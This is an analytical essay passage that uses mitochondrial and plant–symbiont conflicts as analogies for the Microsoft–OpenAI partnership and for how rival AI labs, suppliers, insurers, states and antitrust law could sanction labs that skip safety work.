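The worry about concentrated power is better supported. DeepMind's founders foresaw the problem and secured written terms before they sold, but still could not keep their technology out of one company's control. If a few firms own the chips, the models and the means of distribution, fewer people can refuse an unsafe order, and dissatisfied researchers have fewer places to work. Outsiders also learn less about a lab inside a larger company, which can start or postpone a training run without telling anyone. Anthropic, by contrast, had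 to publish its supply contracts and warn investors about delays because it was selling shares to the public.

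## Conflict that survives inside settled partnerships: Microsoft and OpenAI

Some mitochondrial genes spread in ways that disadvantage genes in the nucleus, even though the host controls the mitochondria. Microsoft and OpenAI, partners since 2019, have also had repeated conflicts. Unlike mitochondria and their hosts, these companies can leave each other, so their conflicts might be ordinary disagreements in a lasting partnership or signs that they are separating.

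### Mitochondria from one parent

In most animals and plants, offspring inherit mitochondria only from their mother. If both parents contributed, unrelated mitochondria would meet in the same cell, and a variant that copied itself faster could spread even if it produced less energy. This happens in baker's yeast, which inherits mitochondria from both parents. Some yeast mitochondria have lost most of their DNA and no longer work, but the remaining DNA copies itself so well that nearly all the offspring of a defective cell and a normal one can inherit the defect.

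Bourke argues that the first multicellular bodies could form without conflict partly because inheriting mitochondria from only one parent had already limited competition among them. But he adds that any major transition can introduce a new conflict. Inheritance through mothers creates one because both sexes pass on nuclear genes, but only females pass on mitochondria.

### Plants that stop making pollen

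Most flowering plants make both seeds and pollen. Mitochondria usually pass only into the seeds, so a mitochondrial gene benefits if the plant stops making pollen and makes more seeds instead.

Suppose a normal plant makes 100 seeds and its pollen fertilizes another 100 on other plants. A mitochondrial mutation that stops pollen production and raises the number of seeds to 110 leaves 10 per cent more copies. A nuclear gene has a one-in-two chance of entering each seed, so it leaves about 100 copies through a normal plant, half of them through pollen, but only 55 through a plant with no pollen. Natural selection therefore favours both the mitochondrial mutation and any nuclear gene that restores the pollen.

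Biologists call this cytoplasmic male sterility, because mitochondria lie in the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. In one type of maize, a mitochondrial gene pieced together from fragments of other DNA makes a protein that damages the tissue around the developing pollen. The nuclear gene *Rf1* reduces the amount of this protein by about 80 per cent and, together with a second nuclear gene, restores the pollen.

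Once every plant in a population has a restorer, the conflict is hard to see. Lila Fishman and John Willis found such a case in 2006 by crossing two species of monkeyflower, *Mimulus guttatus* and *M. nasutus*. Nearly a quarter of the second-generation hybrids with *M. guttatus* mitochondria made no pollen, while all those with *M. nasutus* mitochondria made some. The likely explanation is that *M. guttatus* carries both a sterility gene and a restorer, and that the hybrids without pollen inherited the sterility gene but not the restorer. The restorer had suppressed the effects of the conflict between the nucleus and the mitochondria, but their interests still differed.

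### Mutations that harm only males

A mitochondrial mutation can also persist if it harms males but has no effect on females. Males don't pass on their mitochondria, so selection can't remove the mutation through them. Biologists call this the mother's curse.

The best human evidence comes from a mutation that causes Leber's hereditary optic neuropathy, a form of sight loss that mostly affects men. In 2017, Emmanuel Milot and colleagues published a study that traced the mutation through 290 years of French Canadian family records. Males who carried it left fewer descendants than other males, mainly because more of them died in infancy. Milot's team estimated that the mutation would have become 35.5 per cent rarer each generation if men passed on mitochondria. Instead, their analysis predicted a slight increase, too small to distinguish from no change.

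It is less clear whether such mutations are common. In 2012 Florencia Camus, David Clancy and Damian Dowling put 13 types of mitochondria into fruit flies with the same nuclear genes. The type of mitochondria affected how males aged but had little effect on females, as the hypothesis predicts. In 2016 Jim Mossman and colleagues tested 72 combinations of mitochondria and nuclear genes, measuring how fast flies developed and how many survived to adulthood. They found no evidence that the type of mitochondria affected males and females differently. The two studies measured different traits, so both results could be right. Nuclear genes that repair the damage in males can also spread, which would hide some of the harm.

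Neither kind of conflict has broken up the cell, because the nucleus and mitochondria cannot reproduce apart.

### An exclusive partnership

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI was then a small lab that needed expensive computing, and Microsoft wanted to develop its cloud service, Azure, for large AI systems. The companies announced that Azure would be OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and Microsoft its preferred partner for selling new technology. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft announced another "multiyear, multibillion dollar" investment, which the press reported as $10 billion, and said Azure would run all of OpenAI's research and products. Microsoft's total commitment reached $13 billion, of which it had paid $11.6 billion by September 2025, according to a filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5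 billion loss last quarter*.

This money did not get Microsoft a seat on OpenAI's board, which belonged to a non-profit. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Three days later its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Greg Brockman would join Microsoft, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow them. Altman was back in charge within days, with a mostly new board.

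The old board wanted to be able to dismiss a chief executive without an investor's permission, while Microsoft wanted warning of decisions that could destroy its investment. They settled on a non-voting observer seat for Microsoft, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership. But Microsoft's ability to hire nearly everyone who built the models mattered more than the seat. The board could legally act alone, but OpenAI could not have remained a frontier lab if its staff had left.

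### The clause about artificial general intelligence

OpenAI had also limited Microsoft's licence to technology developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. The clause was meant to keep the most powerful systems under the non-profit's control, but it could end Microsoft's access just when the technology became most valuable.

OpenAI had an incentive to declare AGI early, and Microsoft to deny that it had arrived. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. According to *The Information*, the companies had also privately agreed on a financial test, which required OpenAI's systems to be capable of earning its early investors about $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but applying the test would still have required forecasting it.

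They also came into conflict over computing. OpenAI's needs outgrew what Microsoft could supply, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. In January 2025, when OpenAI announced the Stargate data-centre project, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide new capacity and took a right of first refusal, which gave it the first chance to supply that capacity.

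By then the companies were also competing for customers, and Microsoft had listed OpenAI as a competitor in its 2024 annual report. When OpenAI tried to buy Windsurf in 2025, the two companies reportedly disagreed over whether Microsoft would get access to Windsurf's technology. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to become a more conventional for-profit company, so neither could easily leave the partnership. Ámbito describes almost a year of difficult negotiations before they reached an agreement.

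### Two new agreements

Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their partnership on 28 October 2025 and amended it on 27 April 2026. The terms in the table come from the announcements by OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2026). Neither company has published its negotiating position, so the aims are partly inferred from the terms and press reports.

| Conflict | Microsoft's aim | OpenAI's aim | October 2025 | April 2026 |
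|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Keep OpenAI on Azure | Buy from any cloud company | OpenAI buys another $250 billion from Azure; Microsoft loses its right of first refusal | Azure remains the "primary" cloud |
| Selling the models | Be the only cloud that offers them | Sell through every cloud | Azure remains the only cloud for access through an API, which lets other software use the models, until AGI | Any cloud, but normally Azure first |
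| Licence | Keep access after AGI | Keep AGI out of the licence | To 2032, including models after AGI | Still to 2032, but not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments | Continue after AGI | Limit the total | Continue until experts verify AGI | Continue to 2030 regardless of AGI, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's own AGI research | Compete freely | Prevent a partner from becoming a rival | Allowed, with computing limits if it uses OpenAI's technology | No change announced |
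| Ownership | Keep a large stake | Attract new investors | About 27 per cent, valued at $135 billion | No change announced |

The October agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI could no longer decide alone. In April the companies removed AGI as a reason to stop the payments, as Verdict also reports. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods had also depended on the panel, and the April announcement does not mention that access. But the payments and the main licence now have end dates, so the companies can tell when they expire without agreeing on what AGI is. A safety pact that took effect at some level of AI capability would also depend on deciding whether that level had been reached, so rival labs would need to agree on an independent judge before any of them reached it.

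Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue in April. Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI had already agreed to use Amazon's and Google's clouds. The amendment allowed OpenAI to sell all its products through them.

*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) is almost certainly a late account of the April amendment. It reported in July that the companies had revised their agreement "again", but all the terms it gives match April's, including the non-exclusive licence and the cap on OpenAI's payments, and there is no sign of a third agreement.

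### What Microsoft still earns from OpenAI

Microsoft received $10 billion from its business with OpenAI between July and September 2026, according to a filing of 28 October described in Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). That was about 11 per cent of Microsoft's revenue. It had received $24.1 billion in the whole previous financial year. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, notes that OpenAI brought in more during the quarter than either Xbox or search and advertising.

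In January 2026, OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of the $625 billion that customers had contracted to pay Microsoft in future, or roughly $280 billion, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft’s OpenAI bet drives $7.6 billion profit jump*. Microsoft's AI business depends on OpenAI even more. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, estimates the share in the title from Microsoft's filings. Microsoft could survive without OpenAI, but its AI business would be much smaller.

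The $10 billion includes OpenAI's payments to Microsoft for cloud computing and a share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20 per cent, though neither company has confirmed that figure. Microsoft does not disclose how much comes from each. At the end of September, OpenAI also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for earlier transactions, up from $6 billion in June.

Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI, but its stake fell from 25 per cent in June to 24 per cent in September. Microsoft did not explain the drop. Its percentage would fall if OpenAI issued shares to new investors, even if Microsoft sold none of its own. OpenAI has raised a lot of money, including $122 billion in a round that closed in March, according to Verdict. At that round's valuation of $852 billion, a 24 per cent stake would be worth about $204 billion.

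These payments and the stake can give Microsoft opposing interests. Suppose OpenAI spends $100 on Azure to run a product that brings in $50. It also pays Microsoft a fifth of that revenue, or $10, so it loses $60. If Azure makes $30 of profit on the computing, Microsoft receives $40. Its 24 per cent share of OpenAI's loss is about $14, which leaves it with a net gain of about $26. Microsoft can therefore benefit when OpenAI expands at a loss, much as a mitochondrial gene can benefit when a plant makes more seeds and no pollen.

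If OpenAI buys the computing from Amazon instead, Microsoft gets the $10 but bears the same $14 of losses, so it loses about $4 overall. If OpenAI has also reached the cap on its payments, OpenAI loses $50 and Microsoft loses $12. Both companies would then prefer to stop selling the product at a loss. A shareholding may therefore do more than a cloud contract to align their interests, even though it is a weaker financial tie.

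Microsoft's results already rise and fall with OpenAI's. Its investments in OpenAI reduced its profit by $3.1 billion between July and September 2025, and the press inferred from this that OpenAI had lost about $11.5 billion. In the next quarter, when OpenAI restructured, Microsoft recorded a $7.6 billion gain from the investments. A year after Microsoft's $3.1 billion loss, the quarterly figure was a gain of $207 million, according to Infobae. These swings are weak evidence of how well the companies are cooperating, because they include changes in how Microsoft values its stake.

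### Models of Microsoft's own

Microsoft's earlier terms barred it from pursuing AGI without OpenAI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The day after the October agreement lifted that ban, Nadella told analysts that Microsoft had to fund its own research and models because they would set it apart in the long run. He also said, as quoted in CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*, that Microsoft did not want a cloud business with demand for only one kind of service.

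By April 2026, Microsoft's own models, called MAI, were generating images in Bing and PowerPoint, and Microsoft had begun selling them to other companies, including Shutterstock and the advertising group WPP. It was still using OpenAI's technology to improve its products and lower their costs. In June, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported that Microsoft was building frontier models that could compete directly with OpenAI's.

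Image and transcription models do not replace a frontier language model, so these early products show only that Microsoft is becoming less dependent on OpenAI. Malik reports that Microsoft had also turned to a second supplier, adding Anthropic's Claude models to parts of Copilot, its AI assistant. OpenAI now buys computing from several of Microsoft's competitors.

### A partnership coming apart

Microsoft and OpenAI appear to be slowly separating, even though the money passing between them is growing. Since January 2025, they have settled most of their conflicts by giving each other more freedom, whereas restorer genes suppress a conflict between partners that remain inseparable. OpenAI can now buy computing and sell its models almost anywhere, and Microsoft can build rival models and license technology from other companies. Even before these changes, each company had its own shareholders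 and could in principle have survived the loss of the other, so they never came close to a major transition.

Some terms still tie the companies together. The licence lasts until 2032, and OpenAI can no longer end its payments by declaring AGI. It also still has to buy a great deal from Azure. Even if the whole $10 billion a quarter went towards the extra $250 billion it promised in October 2025, OpenAI would need more than six years to fulfil that commitment. The contract gives Microsoft some protection against hold-up, as Anthropic's minimum purchases do for its suppliers, but it won't necessarily keep the companies together once the purchases are complete.

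The most useful missing figure is how much of the $10 billion pays for computing. If most of it does, and OpenAI is running a growing share of its work on Azure, OpenAI is becoming more dependent on Microsoft despite its new freedom. If much of the money is revenue share, the total overstates how closely the two companies will be tied after 2030, or sooner if OpenAI reaches the undisclosed cap.

The equivalent figure for Microsoft is the share of Copilot's work that OpenAI's models do. If that share stays high after Microsoft has competitive models of its own, OpenAI still provides something Microsoft can't easily replace. If it falls while OpenAI moves more computing to Amazon, Google and Oracle, the two companies could be ordinary competitors well before the licence expires. A new agreement to share models or profits beyond 2032 would be the strongest evidence that they are staying partners.

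## Choosing and punishing partners: what could hold a safety coalition together

Microsoft and OpenAI are free to leave each other, and many partnerships in nature last because the partners have that freedom. A partner that stops cooperating can lose whatever the other side was providing.

In biology, partner choice means picking, keeping or leaving partners according to how well they cooperate. Sanctioning means harming a partner, or withholding a benefit from it, because it cooperated less. West and colleagues argue that sanctions can sustain cooperation even when the symbionts in a host are unrelated to one another, but that active repression of competition played only a small part in the major transitions. Sanctions therefore mainly help partners cooperate without merging, and most AI safety proposals require no more than that from rival developers.

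### Soybeans, fungi and figs

In 2003 Toby Kiers and three colleagues tested whether soybeans penalize bacteria that supply no nitrogen. The rhizobia in soybean nodules get this nitrogen from the air, so the researchers replaced the air around the roots with argon and oxygen, which left the bacteria almost no nitrogen to convert. They then compared these forced cheats with cooperators of the same strain, so genetic differences could not explain the results.

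The test covered whole plants, half of a plant's roots, and single nodules. Bacteria that could not supply nitrogen reproduced about half as much as the others. The comparisons within a single plant are the most informative, because a plant short of nitrogen everywhere might have starved all its nodules alike. Measurements suggested that the plant was letting less oxygen into the nodules that had stopped supplying nitrogen.

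Plants also trade with mycorrhizal fungi, which live in their roots and exchange phosphorus from the soil for sugar. Each plant usually trades with several fungi and each fungus with several plants, so both can favour their better partners. In 2011 Kiers and another team grew a small relative of clover with three species of fungus, one of which passes on more phosphorus than the others. When they gave the plants carbon dioxide containing a heavy form of carbon, more of that carbon ended up in that species than in the other two.

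Fungal species differ in many other ways, so the researchers also grew roots in divided dishes and varied how much phosphorus a fungus could offer. Both sides had some control over the exchange. The roots sent more carbon to the fungus that had more phosphorus, and when the researchers varied the roots' sugar instead, the fungus sent more phosphorus to the roots that had more sugar.

The terms can still be very unequal. In 2012, Florian Walder and colleagues connected flax and sorghum through a shared fungal network. The sorghum supplied most of the carbon, but the flax received up to 94 per cent of the nitrogen and phosphorus the network delivered. The sorghum grew almost as well as it would have otherwise, so it may have been giving away carbon it could easily spare.

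Charlotte Jandér and Allen Herre studied penalties in the wild in 2010, using six species of fig tree in Panama, each with its own species of wasp. A female wasp enters a fig, pollinates its flowers and lays eggs in some of them. In some species she gathers and spreads the pollen, which takes time and energy, while in others it sticks to her body. The researchers put wasps with and without pollen into figs and counted their offspring.

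In wasp species that work to pollinate, wasps without pollen always left fewer offspring. Trees dropped many unpollinated figs, killing the larvae inside, and fewer larvae matured in the figs that remained. In species that pollinate without effort, the researchers found no such penalty. Wild wasps without pollen turned up only in the species that work to pollinate, and they were rarer where the penalty was harsher. This pattern is consistent with the penalty keeping cheats rare, but six species are too few to show that it did.

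A 2012 follow-up study with Ellen Simms found that in one of the species, the tree responds to the state of the whole fig, so a wasp without pollen escapes the penalty if another wasp has pollinated the same fig. A safety coalition that measured only the industry's total number of accidents would likewise fail to detect a developer that neglected safety while others did the work.

### Punishment or thrift

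These responses may have evolved because they save resources, even though they look like punishment. In 2010 Glen Weyl, Megan Frederickson, Douglas Yu and Naomi Pierce compared them with employment contracts. An employer may pay a poor worker less because the worker has brought in less money, or may spend extra money to punish the worker as a deterrent. A soybean that starves a failing nodule could be doing the equivalent of paying less. It saves resources whether the nodule failed because its bacteria cheated or because something damaged it.

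In their model, costly punishment was unlikely to evolve from nothing. They argued that partner-fidelity feedback better fitted the published data on legumes, and on yucca plants and the moths that pollinate them. Frederickson added in 2013 that cheats seem too rare in the fig, yucca and legume partnerships to have caused sanctions to evolve. The plants' responses may instead have evolved as adaptations to ordinary variation among partners, or may have existed before any cheats appeared.

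Kiers, Herre and two others defended the idea of sanctions in 2011. Supporters generally define a sanction by its effect on the uncooperative partner, so it need not have evolved as retaliation or reduce the host's fitness. They can also reply that cheats may be rare because sanctions work. The rarity of cheats today is weak evidence about the distant past, and it doesn't show that cheats caused the response to evolve.

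Both sides agree that cheats do worse. Their dispute matters for companies because a response that saves money is easier to rely on than one that costs it. A bank that refuses to lend to a reckless lab protects itself, whether or not it is committed to AI safety.

### When honesty pays

Suppose a partner saves c by cheating. The other side imposes a cost s on the cheats it catches, and it catches a cheat with probability d. It also makes mistakes, and penalizes an honest partner with probability e. A cheat gains c and expects to lose d × s, while an honest partner expects to lose e × s. Honesty therefore pays when

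(d − e) × s > c.

With c = 10, s = 30 and e = 0.1, a d of 0.6 makes the left side 15, so cooperating is the better choice. If d falls to 0.4, the left side is 9 and cheating is better. Cooperating and cheating are equally good when d is about 0.43.

A harsher penalty can make up for poor detection, but it also increases what honest partners lose when they are punished by mistake. If d is only 0.15, s has to exceed 200. An honest partner would then expect to lose at least 20 this way, twice what cheating would save, and might prefer not to join.

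The rule also depends on somebody carrying out the sanction. Suppose a member who expels a cheat gives up 8, and each of the coalition's five members, including that one, gains 3. The coalition as a whole is 7 better off, but the member who acts is 5 worse off, so every member would rather leave the job to another.

Sanctioning a partner is less of a sacrifice when a better one is available, so whether a partner is worth keeping can depend on the alternatives. In 2021 Annet Westhoek and colleagues gave pea plants a strain of rhizobia that fixed some nitrogen, but less than a normal strain. The plants supported this strain well when the only alternative fixed none, but reduced its carbon supply when a better strain was present.

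### What the labs can see of one another

The main safety association of frontier developers is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Members fund safety research and compare practices. In March 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

A member learns what the others choose to report but cannot inspect their training runs, so d is low. The forum could withhold its warnings and the good reputation that comes with membership, but no member needs either to train its next model, so s is low too. There is no public record of the forum penalizing a member.

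Embedded evaluators could raise d, because an evaluator inside a lab could notice a skipped test that rivals would never hear about. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit such evaluators. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies considering such pacts, describes evaluators from organizations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, with continuing access to a lab's internal systems, training and safety practices.

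Evaluators help hold a coalition together only if they can report their findings beyond the lab they evaluate. Otherwise, the other members are no better at detecting cheats than before. An evaluator who needs a lab's permission for access may also hesitate to criticize it, and the labs were already giving evaluators less access than they had promised.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text. Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

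- controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

The signatories also agreed to meet to set safety standards, and accepted that turning these steps into law may make sense. For now the accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The four layers could help each company detect its own failures. They do much less to help one company detect another's, because each company's reports go to its own board. The published terms also include no penalty.

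According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the signatories have no common auditor and no single method of testing. A company that can choose its auditor can also choose a lenient one. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this problem in an experiment on factories in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

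AI labs' earlier promises have gone unenforced. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then, said it would finish within three months, and took about six. Critics complained, but xAI faced no other known consequences.

### Two industries that policed themselves

Other industries have tried regulating themselves both with and without penalties. American chemical makers launched a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Their trade association required members to take part but did little to check compliance or punish violations. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than chemical companies outside the programme.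 They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

Nuclear power companies did better after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends inspectors, many of them on loan from other power companies, to rate every plant. A plant's rating affects what its owner pays for insurance. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the institute warned the owner of Peach Bottom, a badly run plant in Pennsylvania, for years without much effect. After federal regulators found operators asleep and closed the plant in 1987, the institute wrote a scathing letter to the company's board, and the top executives soon left.

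The institute had been detecting the problem all along, but power companies took its warnings more seriously after the government closed the plant. AI labs have the same shared interest in preventing one another's accidents, but no regulator that can shut them down. Power companies also mostly served separate regions, so they lost little by letting each other's engineers into their plants. A frontier lab that did so would reveal its methods to its closest competitors.

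### Who else could impose a cost

If the labs won't punish one another, companies and people they depend on might.

| Sanctioner | What it can see | What it can withhold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and cloud suppliers | How much computing a lab buys | The computing | Losing a very large customer |
| Customers | Public failures | Revenue | Skipped tests are invisible to them |
| Insurers | What a lab discloses to get cover | Cover, or a low premium | The worst losses exceed any policy |
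| Staff | Many internal decisions | Their work | The most careful people may leave first |
| US states | Published plans, incident reports and, later, audits | Money, through fines | The fines are small |
| US government | Whatever the law lets it demand | Contracts, or permission to release a model | Congress has not passed the necessary laws |

Suppliers could impose by far the largest s, since no lab can train a frontier model without chips. But Anthropic's commitments of about $900 billion are mostly its suppliers' future income, so enforcing a safety rule against Anthropic would be extremely expensive for them. Google and SpaceX also compete with Anthropic. If either cut off Anthropic's computing, citing safety, other labs could not easily tell whether Anthropic had cheated or a competitor was using safety as a pretext. This uncertainty means a high e in the rule above.

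Sanctioners need alternatives, and customers of AI labs have them. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted "at least five frontier AI labs" in March. But customers mostly choose on quality and price, and a large customer can penalize a lab for restraint. In February 2026 the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A coalition of careful labs would need customers who favor labs that show restraint.

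Insurers have an incentive to charge riskier labs more, because doing so protects their own money. But in late 2025 several large insurers asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from their ordinary business policies. An insurer that withdraws from the whole market penalizes careful and reckless labs alike, so d − e is zero. Insurance would restrain labs only if insurers could tell careful labs from reckless ones, which probably requires the kind of audits labs are just beginning to allow.

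Staff see far more than any outsider. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly in September, giving as one reason that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* counts his warning among the causes of growing public alarm. But a single resignation does little harm to a lab, while the person who resigns gives up a salary and perhaps valuable shares. Staff have more power when they act together, as OpenAI's did in 2023 when their mass threat to leave brought Altman back. However, they used that power to reverse a decision by the board whose job was to restrain the company.

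### State laws and federal prosecutors

Several states have begun to require what the labs had only promised. In *United States*, Tam describes a California law, in force since January 2026, that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. Connecticut's narrower law covers internal reporting of risks and protection for whistleblowers.

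The audits should raise d, but the fines are tiny for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in an average of $1 million about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. Even with perfect detection, fines this small would not deter a lab from skipping a test that would delay a model by a week. A violation might cost the lab more indirectly, if customers, insurers or a jury treated it as evidence of carelessness.

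Federal prosecutors have added another indirect penalty. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice announced guidance for judging the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) reports that it emphasizes continuous monitoring, independent testing and limits on what automated systems may do. The guidance creates no new crime, but prosecutors already consider a company's compliance efforts when they decide whether to charge it, so a lab that kept its promises under the accord could expect better treatment after an accident than one that ignored them.

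### Agreeing to slow down

Rival labs would strengthen a safety coalition most by agreeing on limits for everyone, but the Sherman Act of 1890, an American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or innovation. Congress has given joint research ventures partial protection, including lower damages if they notify the government in advance, but a pact to delay research might not qualify.

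Supporters of an exemption can argue that competition is causing the danger. In July 2026 the leading labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. If each lab would be more careful provided the others were, an agreement gives customers a safer product that no lab would offer alone. Amodei asked only for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations.

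Companies that cooperate face a legal risk whatever the government thinks, because private plaintiffs can sue. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a proposed class action against the four companies over the alleged slowdown, which became news on 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay. The four plaintiffs pay for chatbots and say an agreement between the companies made their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that AI should slow down for safety but object to companies arranging it among themselves. To win, they will have to prove an agreement, since competitors may lawfully respond to each other's public announcements. Plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect three times their losses, so even a weak claim may discourage cooperation.

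Opponents reply that the labs can already do everything safety requires, because each can delay its own models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, and they can share technical warnings. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division until 2024, said that AI companies don't have to coordinate to deliver safe products, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", by which he meant that the leading companies want protection from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under a waiver. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse.

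Past cases also support the opponents. American engineers once banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because the legal test is how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for the public. In 2021, European regulators fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, though the carmakers were able to. *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026), a survey of lawyers' views of the labs' plans, cites that case. A pact over AI safety could go wrong in the same way if its members agreed on a low standard that none of them had to exceed.

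The strongest argument for a pact is that pauses by single companies have been short. A lab can wait two months alone, but it is much less likely to wait two years while a competitor keeps going. The strongest objection to letting the labs write the pact is that outsiders could not tell a slowdown for safety from one that protected profits. Outside evaluators would also help distinguish the two, so the case for an exemption should become stronger as inspection improves.

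### Where the agencies stand

American companies have had no general official guidance on working with competitors since December 2024, when the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the guidelines issued in 2000. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that the Justice Department and the FTC asked in February 2026 for public comments on a replacement and closed the inquiry in May. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the agencies were still working on the replacement in July.

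The agencies still have a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which says that sharing technical information about threats is unlikely to break the law. Mondaq points out that the statement covers warnings about attacks or flaws in models far more clearly than it covers an agreement about release dates or the pace of research.

In September, Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust work, said the administration was considering updating that statement to cover AI. He also offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern, but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that by 7 October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The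 labs disagreed about whether they needed one. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption before starting on safety, and its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

Most of the antitrust experts the Chamber of Commerce consulted in November for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. Such a letter would suit evaluators and shared tests well. It would be less useful for a long slowdown, because it does not bind private plaintiffs and the next administration could take a different position.

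### Shutting a company out

A coalition could also refuse to deal with a company that broke its rules, but courts are suspicious of joint refusals by rivals. In the 1930s, American dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1941, even though they argued that the copying was wrongful. The AI labs' alliance against model copying should be legally safer if members only exchange warnings and each decides alone which accounts to block. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, would not discuss that alliance in April but said his team was monitoring such cooperation, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

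A coalition can sometimes legally expel a member. In 1985 the Supreme Court considered a cooperative of office-supply shops that had expelled a member without a hearing. It held that such an expulsion is automatically illegal only in special cases, for example if the group has market power or controls something a business needs to compete. The Frontier Model Forum could probably stop sending warnings to a member that broke its rules. The leading labs and their suppliers would be in much greater legal danger if they agreed to deny a company chips, though that would be a stronger sanction.

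A fair procedure would improve a coalition's legal position and lower e. If a neutral body published its rules in advance, heard the accused company's defence and judged every member by the same tests, honest members would have less to fear from mistakes or rivals acting in bad faith. The case for expulsion would still be weak if the coalition excluded companies that met its standards, or set standards that only its founders could afford to meet.

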